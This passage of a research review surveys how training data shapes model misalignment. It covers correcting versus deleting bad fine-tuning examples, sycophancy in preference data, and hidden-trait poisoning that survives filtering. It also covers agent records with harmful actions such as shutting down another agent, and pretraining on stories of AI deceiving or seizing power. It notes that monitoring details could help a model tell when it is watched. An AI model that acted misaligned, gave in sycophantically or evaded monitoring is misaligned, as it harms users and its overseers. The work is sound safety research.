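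Correcting the examples also worked better than deleting them with a different model, Gemma 4 12B, and with risky financial advice. *Safety Pretraining* reports a similar advantage for rewriting unsafe web text. The corrected content seems to matter, because rewording the bad advice without correcting it had no clear benefit.

### Does the remaining share of bad advice explain the gap?

Deletion shrinks the dataset, so the share of bad examples falls less than it does after correction. If a dataset starts half bad and the developer treats a fraction *f* of the bad examples, the bad share becomes

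*(1 − f) / (2 − f)* after deletion, and *(1 − f) / 2* after correction.

For *f* = 0.5, that is 33% after deletion and 25% after correction. Epifano trained every version for the same number of steps, so after deletion the model also saw each remaining bad example more often. The table also includes two controls in which Epifano replaced a quarter of the bad examples with an equal number of good ones.

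| Change to the data | Bad share left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 28.5% |
| Delete a quarter | 42.9% | 26.8% |
| Delete a quarter, add human answers on unrelated topics | 37.5% | 26.3% |
| Delete a quarter, add correct answers to new medical questions | 37.5% | 23.1% |
| Correct a quarter | 37.5% | 19.5% |
| Delete half | 33.3% | 26.3% |
| Correct half | 25% | 14.1% |

The share of bad examples alone can't explain the gap. Deleting half the bad examples left a smaller share of them than correcting a quarter did, but led to a much higher rate of misalignment. The human answers about subjects such as bicycles and pets reduced the share to 37.5% with almost no benefit.

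Correct medical answers did more, accounting for about half of the gap between deleting and correcting a quarter of the examples (3.7 of 7.3 percentage points). Their gain over deletion was about the same in three further training runs. The rest of the gap may come from correcting the specific questions that had bad answers, although that difference was statistically clear in only one of the two sets of runs.

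Other experiments also suggest that the share of bad examples alone doesn't reliably predict whether a model becomes misaligned. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports training six models on data that was half bad advice and half ordinary chat. Only one showed significant misalignment, at 18%.

The timing of the corrections may matter more than their number. Epifano took the models trained on the untouched data and briefly trained them further on the 1,712 corrected answers. Misalignment fell from 28.5% to 2.4%, compared with 19.5% when the same corrections were mixed into the original training. Correct answers to other medical questions worked about as well, at 2.5%, while ordinary chats reduced it only to 14.9%. But Dubiński and colleagues found that further training on harmless data can hide misalignment until a prompt resembles the bad training data, and Epifano didn't test for this.

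Finding the examples to correct was harder than correcting them. The best attribution method predicted the effect of removing groups of examples with a correlation of 0.87 on the ten groups used to develop it, but −0.05 on 20 new random groups. A model judge cost only a few dollars and chose better examples to correct. The judge's task was easy here too, though, because the bad medical advice was openly harmful.

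### Two faults in preference data

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) traces an unintended fault in Olmo 2. After preference training with DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model began answering some harmful requests it had previously refused, provided they came with a formatting instruction.

The researchers collected 150 requests that the model refused before DPO and answered afterwards. Much as DataShield does, they subtracted the average activation over the refusals from the average over the harmful answers, which gave a direction, *v*, for the change in behaviour. They scored each pair in the preference data by

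*score = cos(h(preferred) − h(rejected), v)*

where *h* is again the average activation over an answer. A high score suggests that the pair pushes the model towards the harmful behaviour. In the highest-scoring pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused.

Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs cut harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on those pairs instead cut harmful answers by 78%, so correction again worked better than deletion. Twenty models had written the answers in the dataset, and leaving out data from the worst four cut harmful answers by 84%. At 30,000 pairs, the probe also beat a model judge and a gradient method at about a tenth of the cost, although both did better than the probe when the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs.

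The same kind of probe failed on sycophancy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested whether Olmo 3 would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. It did so 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. Removing up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs had little effect.

The preference data contained almost no examples of the behaviour for a filter to remove. Only 11 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. Preferred answers agreed with the user slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% versus 6.4%).

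The cause seems to be which models wrote the answers. In half the pairs, Qwen3-32B had written the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. The larger model is 22.5 times as likely as the smaller one to give in to a user's objection. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and training on them with the labels reversed produced 0.6%. Across 15 pairings of models, the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained models' rates.

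About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so a developer could delete more than 70% of the data without reducing the effect. Blank and colleagues recommend using writers with similar rates of sycophancy, or having a judge choose answers from a large pool of models. They tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and only on multiple-choice questions.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

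Subliminal learning is an extreme case of a trait spreading through data that shows no sign of it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. A "teacher" model told to love cats continues lists of random numbers, and software discards any reply that contains anything but numbers. After training on those numbers, a "student" model often names the cat as its favourite animal. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model.

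It is still uncertain how the trait passes from teacher to student. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, attribute most of the effect to a single direction in the model's activations. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, trace it to about 5% to 18% of the tokens, and report that rewording the prompts or mixing data from several teachers mostly suppresses the effect.

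Data that is harmless in one training run can be harmful in another. Feng and colleagues trained student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student named the cat 3% of the time when training updated all its parameters, but 87% of the time when training updated only a very small set of added parameters. With 500,000 lists, both kinds of training transferred the preference strongly. Inspecting the data alone therefore can't show how much of a trait will transfer.

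Phantom transfer is a related effect in ordinary instruction data. Draganov and colleagues used it for their poisoning attack, which survived filtering and rewriting. The hidden bias also passed between unrelated models. For example, after training on data written by one of Google's Gemma models, Qwen3 14B named Ronald Reagan as its favourite in 96% of answers and Llama 3.1 8B in 74%, compared with none after training on clean data. Gemma 4 12B named him in only 6%.

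Phantom transfer may be easier to explain than subliminal learning. The post *Subliminal Learning Across Models* says that the text still contains associations with its target, so the effect isn't strictly subliminal. Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work in which people and model judges could often identify the bias by reading the data. But the signs are faint and spread across thousands of answers, so they are of little use to a filter that judges one answer at a time.

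In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) looked for a similar effect in data for training agents. A model generated about 1,000 records of an agent using software tools. In some records, the agent took harmful actions, such as shutting down another agent's process. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on different versions of the data and measured how often the resulting models leaked confidential information in a simulated company.

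| Training data | Leaks |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| Records with harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same records with harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
| Records written as harmless from the start, by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Records written as harmless from the start, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| ToolACE, a public dataset of tool use | 7.3% |

Removing the harmful actions made no real difference. Dixit concludes that the instruction to write harmful records affected the rest of each record too. This effect can explain only part of the increase, since records that Gemini wrote as harmless caused more than half of it. Gemini also did the filtering and may have left some suspicious steps in place. The leak test used a single scenario, and the models showed no scheming in a separate set of tests.

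### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in whether a single example reveals the fault, how widely the cause is spread through the data, and how much of it the researchers removed.

| Behaviour | Visible in single examples? | Data removed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment from financial advice | Yes | 97% of the bad examples | Disappeared |
| Misalignment from medical advice | Yes | 50% of the bad examples | Fell by 2 percentage points |
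| Harmful answers in Olmo 2 | Often | 8% of all pairs | Fell by 63% |
| Assistant habits in Olmo 3 | Sometimes | 10% or 25% of all examples | Generally no better than random removal |
| Sycophancy in Olmo 3 | No | Up to 23% of all pairs | Little change |
| Leaks by an agent | Not after filtering | All the harmful actions found | No real change |

The results for financial and medical advice are compatible. Both kinds of bad advice are easy to recognise, but Epifano deliberately left at least half of the bad medical advice in place, while Rosser and Lee's judge removed nearly all of the bad financial advice. Deleting 97% of the bad medical advice would probably have worked too. Recall is therefore very important, because the few examples a filter misses may be enough to keep the behaviour going.

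High recall doesn't help if the fault isn't in particular examples. SafeTulu's filter made models safer, but much of their vulnerability remained. Changing which model wrote the data affected sycophancy and the agent's leaks more than filtering the data did. Developers therefore need to record which model wrote each answer, and with what instructions, since they can't reliably work this out later from the text.

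A developer who doesn't know which kind of fault a model has can train small versions of it on three variants of the data: one with the suspect examples deleted, one with their answers replaced, and one with the same number of examples deleted at random. If targeted deletion does no better than random deletion, a stricter version of the same filter is unlikely to help. The main obstacle is the time and money needed for retraining, which took most of both in Rosser and Lee's project, even with only 1% of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data.

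## Should harmful text be removed before pretraining?

By the time fine-tuning starts, the base model has already trained on trillions of tokens of web text, and Rosser and Lee's results suggest that many of an assistant's habits come from earlier training. Some researchers therefore filter the pretraining text instead of the fine-tuning data, but they disagree about whether this makes models safer.

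Supporters of filtering argue that a model can't misuse what it never learned. If so, a model trained on filtered text should fail questions about the missing subject, and an attacker should need a lot of data to teach the model that subject. Opponents argue that a model has to see harmful text to recognise it and avoid writing it, so filtering should make a model worse at detecting such text and harder to train not to write it. Experiments support both sides' predictions, but mostly for different kinds of harm.

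### Leaving out dangerous biology

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known experiment in favour of removal. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice questions about laboratory knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to dangerous subjects.

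Their filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a blocklist that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. The list has about 6,000 terms, according to the *Deep Ignorance* post by EleutherAI, which co-led the project. Any document with at least two of these terms goes to a small classifier, which decides whether to remove it. A page advising people to cover their coughs might reach the classifier because it mentions pathogens, but the classifier should keep it. More than 90% of documents never reach the classifier, so the filter used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

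The team also tried a stricter filter, which skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught. It removed 8.4% of the main pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in a final stage of higher-quality text. The milder filter used the classifier only in that final stage, where it removed 5.0% of documents.

When the test didn't list the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. When it did list them, filtering lowered scores less than circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its activations when they represent the target knowledge. The team found no loss in the filtered models' unrelated abilities.

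But filtering was much harder to undo. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly weakened circuit breaking, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, since an attacker who can run 100 can probably run thousands. They expect attackers to be limited mainly by a lack of good data, because creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. Good data would be easier to get if somebody published a dataset of truly dangerous material.

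Filtering also gives no protection when the knowledge is in the prompt. The team had Claude write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract, which an agent could find with a search tool. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

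Anthropic found a smaller effect with a filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of what the model knew beyond chance:

*(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33*

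Filtering didn't make general knowledge, coding or prose significantly worse. But the unfiltered model had little knowledge to begin with, so the result is limited evidence about more capable models.

The same project shows that a classifier's test scores can be a poor guide to how well it filters real text. A large model prompted with a written policy scored highest on synthetic documents, with an F1 of 0.96. When Chen and colleagues added it as a second check on real pretraining text, the filter stopped working, and harmful knowledge rose slightly. A smaller fine-tuned classifier, with an F1 of 0.94, worked better alone.

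Developers of models trained on DNA and proteins also rely on removing harmful data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Evo 2, whose training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes.

### Cutting tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or delete a whole page, even if only one sentence is a problem. For example, an article about growing vegetables in water may mention *E. coli* and salmonella once. Models can learn from such fragments, as GPT-2 did when it picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages. To catch every fragment, the filter would have to delete a lot of harmless text.

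In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. One version masked the loss on the medical tokens. The other also replaced them with a placeholder, so the model couldn't read them as context.

One study trained models of 521 million parameters with between 3% and 50% of tokens filtered out. At the same loss on medical text, filtering tokens harmed the models' predictions on biology papers less than filtering whole documents did.

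To measure how this changes with size, they compared each filtered model with models trained on unfiltered text. If *C* is the computation used to train the filtered model, and *C₀* is what an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well, then

*slowdown = C / C₀*

For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was a factor of about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. An unfiltered model would therefore match the token-filtered one on medical text after less than 1/7,000 of the training. Both methods worked better on larger models. The slowdown is based on loss, which is a somewhat abstract measure, but the large filtered models also scored near chance on two medical exams.

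The advantage was smaller against fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford measured how many tokens of medical text an attacker would need to make a model match the unfiltered one. Token removal required 13 times as many as RMU, a method for making a trained model forget a subject. Document filtering required only 1.5 times as many, a much smaller lead than in *Deep Ignorance*. The two projects used different subjects, defences and measures, any of which might explain the gap. Larger models also needed less data, relative to their original training, to regain the knowledge, although this proportion fell more slowly for filtering than for RMU.

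*Bergson* (2026) provides some independent evidence that a few tokens matter much more than others. It describes fine-tuning a filtered *Deep Ignorance* model on biosecurity text and estimating each token's influence on the test. Filtering tokens by their influence raised the test loss by 0.062, while filtering at random raised it by 0.003.

Developers may be able to do more than remove harmful text. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) pretrained models on filtered text, interspersed with steps that deliberately raised the loss on medical text. At a billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to undo this training as to undo filtering alone.

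### Can a model refuse what it doesn't know?

If the second position is right, a model without medical knowledge should have trouble learning to refuse medical questions. Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everyday requests. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more everyday requests. The document-filtered model refused everyday requests almost as often as health questions.

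Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is an easy but crude distinction. In a related test, simple classifiers trained on the filtered models' activations could separate medicine from other subjects, but had more trouble separating neurology from infectious disease.

In Lee, Han and Yun's tagging experiments, models with more hazardous knowledge were more selective in what they refused. This seems to conflict with Rathi and Radford's results, but the difference may come from the tasks. Lee, Han and Yun's models had to distinguish dangerous biology from ordinary virology, while Rathi and Radford's only had to distinguish health questions from everyday requests. A model that lacks a whole subject can probably refuse all of it, but may not be able to refuse only the dangerous part.

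### Adding 4chan

The best-known experiment in favour of keeping harmful text concerns toxicity. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models on C4, the filtered web text described earlier, and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, training two models at each step.

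They expected the extra toxic text to give the model a more distinct internal representation of toxicity. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

*E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, over all j ≠ i*

Here *v_i* is the unit vector for concept *i*. An entanglement of 0 means that the concept has its own direction, and 1 means that it shares its direction completely with another concept. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, a rare pattern's entanglement fell as the pattern became more common in the training data. If toxicity has its own direction, developers can suppress it with less damage to other concepts.

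Classifiers trained on the language models' activations detected toxicity about one percentage point more accurately on average when the pretraining data was 25% 4chan than when it contained none. The difference was larger in the few parts of the network that steering uses. Steering here means shifting the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity while the model generates text.

The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan data, the proportion that worked best with steering. Both models were given 3,000 prompts from each of two test sets, and Perspective API scored the toxicity of their text from 0 to 100.

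| Method of reducing toxicity | Toxigen, clean | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

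The 4chan model was more toxic than the comparison model by default but less toxic after every treatment. Strong steering produced the lowest toxicity scores, but it also raised the 4chan model's loss on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23, so the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token fell by almost half. Weak steering and DPO are better evidence because they cut toxicity with little damage to the model. DPO is also the closest of these treatments to how developers train chat models.

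The results for jailbreaks are weaker. With strong steering, an automatic attack succeeded against the clean model on 46% of 200 harmful requests and against the 4chan model on 38.5%. The difference of 15 requests could be chance. Without steering, both rates were at least 80%.

Li and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Longpre and colleagues, in which filtering toxic text from pretraining data made a model worse at identifying toxicity and at most kinds of question answering. Toxicity filters have other drawbacks, such as removing more mentions of women than of men.

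These findings don't mean that developers should collect abusive text, because the steered models became more toxic again once 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data. Li and colleagues say that developers would have to find the right amount by experiment. A developer who does nothing further after pretraining would be better off with the clean data.

### Rewriting the text or labelling it

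Developers can also keep the subject matter and change how the text presents it. *Safety Pretraining*, by Pratyush Maini and colleagues, combines several ways of doing this in SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

Two classifiers score each web page from 0 to 5 for harm, and the team uses the higher score because it would rather flag too much than too little. A language model then rewrites harmful pages to explain their context. For example, it turned the caption of a postcard of a 1920 lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. Pages that score 4 or 5 become dialogues in which somebody makes a harmful request and gets a polite refusal with reasons. Another dataset turns those dialogues into educational articles. A special token marks the harmful text that remains, and when the model is used, software steers it away from continuations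 likely to produce that token.

Together these steps cut the attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4%, with some increase in over-refusal. Because that drop reflects several changes, it doesn't show that removing text helped. O'Brien and colleagues note that Maini's team and Li's team both found that safety-trained models were sometimes less robust to certain attacks when they had been pretrained on filtered data rather than unfiltered data. Rewriting may help because it gives the model something better to learn, which is the same reason correction worked better than deletion in the fine-tuning experiments.

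It seems to matter when a model learns the special token. Maini and colleagues report that a model that first learned the token's meaning in fine-tuning lost the association after further training on harmless data, so they introduce the token in pretraining.

*IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) uses influence functions to find the tokens that contribute most to toxic behaviour, then suppresses their effect during training without removing whole documents.

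### Stories about well-behaved AI

Web text also contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model told that it is an AI assistant might imitate those systems. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary data, and another on data filtered with a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

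Each test question described a situation and offered a good and a bad action. The researchers wrote synthetic documents about the situations in the "article" questions but not the "textbook" ones. The table gives the share of bad choices before any fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
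| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removal helped, but adding good examples helped much more, and doing both was about as effective as only adding good examples. Tice and colleagues point out that in many of the added documents, the AI considers the harmful option and rejects it. The filtered model had seen almost no examples of this. Because the filter removed most discussion of AI, good or bad, the experiment can't show how much of the filter's benefit came from removing the bad examples.

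The advantage lasted through fine-tuning and DPO. When the models were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose badly 9% of the time on the article questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model with good examples scored four percentage points lower on average across seven general benchmarks.

The benefit faded in tests more realistic than multiple-choice questions, which measure the answers a model selects rather than how it would act. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes training a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of the same documents, followed by reasoning training without safety training. Documents about well-behaved AI still helped slightly on the original multiple-choice questions. In conversation tests, documents about badly behaved AI usually helped about as much as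 those about well-behaved AI. In agent tests, neither kind made a consistent difference.

OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may make the subject of misbehaviour more prominent, so the model later learns good conduct faster. That would fit the 4chan result. But OpenAI added the documents only after pretraining and didn't test removal, so its results don't contradict the fall from 45% to 31%.

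Other documents may work better. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the written specification for the models' behaviour, before the usual alignment training. This substantially reduced misbehaviour by agents.

### Does enough computation make filters unnecessary?

A third line of research casts doubt on filtering for quality. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) made five filtered versions of 670 million tokens of raw web text from Common Crawl. These included an English-only version, one without repetitive pages, and the output of a full quality pipeline that kept 2.1% of the text. Small models did better with filtering, but models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the unfiltered text when trained for long enough.

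Large models benefited even from pages with the words in random order. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can learn from such pages which words tend to occur together, while keeping the useless text from interfering with the rest of what it learns.

This applies when computation is plentiful and text is scarce. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so the models had to be trained on them many times. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all of Common Crawl would beat training on a standard filtered version only at about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs.

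The result has little direct bearing on harmful text, because the filters screened for poor writing and the tests measured prediction and general knowledge, not safety. If anything, it strengthens the case for removing dangerous knowledge. A model that can learn from scrambled pages can probably also learn from the few dangerous pages that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford raise this risk for very large models.

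### Knowledge and manner

Distinguishing dangerous knowledge from toxic behavior resolves much of the dispute. O'Brien and colleagues propose this distinction to explain why their filter worked and others didn't. The steps for growing a particular pathogen are precise and appear in few documents, so a model that isn't trained on those documents can't easily work out the steps. But insulting somebody takes no special knowledge. A model trained on clean text still learns the words and what hurts people, and one rude prompt may be enough to make it combine them into an insult.

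The same reasoning applies to many requests in chat logs. To write a polite letter asking an elderly customer for her PIN, a model only needs to know how to write polite letters, and no pretraining filter could remove that ability. Teaching the model to refuse is the better approach for these requests.

Yet many developers start by removing the other kind of text. For Beam, Reflection removed sexual content and personal data before pretraining, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* leaves detecting specific harms to future work. Removing personal data makes sense on this view, since a phone number is also a precise fact that appears in few places. The safety case for removing sexual content is weaker, although a company may have other reasons to do it.

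The distinction between knowledge and conduct doesn't settle every case. Discussion of misbehaving AI concerns conduct, yet removing it reduced bad choices. Some of that discussion is also technical knowledge, and Tice and colleagues suggest that developers may still want to remove detailed accounts of how people monitor a model's reasoning, because they could help a model work out when somebody is watching. Even for knowledge, a developer has to weigh safety against a model's ability to tell a dangerous question from an ordinary one.

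Direct comparisons are rare. The closest is in *Deep Ignorance*, where O'Brien and colleagues tested attacks on both Maini's models and their own. Maini's models filtered for general harm didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and they were vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. That supports the distinction, but the two sets of models also differ in size, training data and filter. Rathi and Radford argue for a similar distinction but tested only medicine, and Li and colleagues tested only toxicity.

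A cleaner test would train four models on different versions of the same web text: one unfiltered, one without dangerous biology, one without toxic text and one without either. All four would then get the same safety training and be tested with the same attacks. Tice and colleagues say one run at their scale takes about 20,000 hours on an H100 chip, so all four would take about 80,000.
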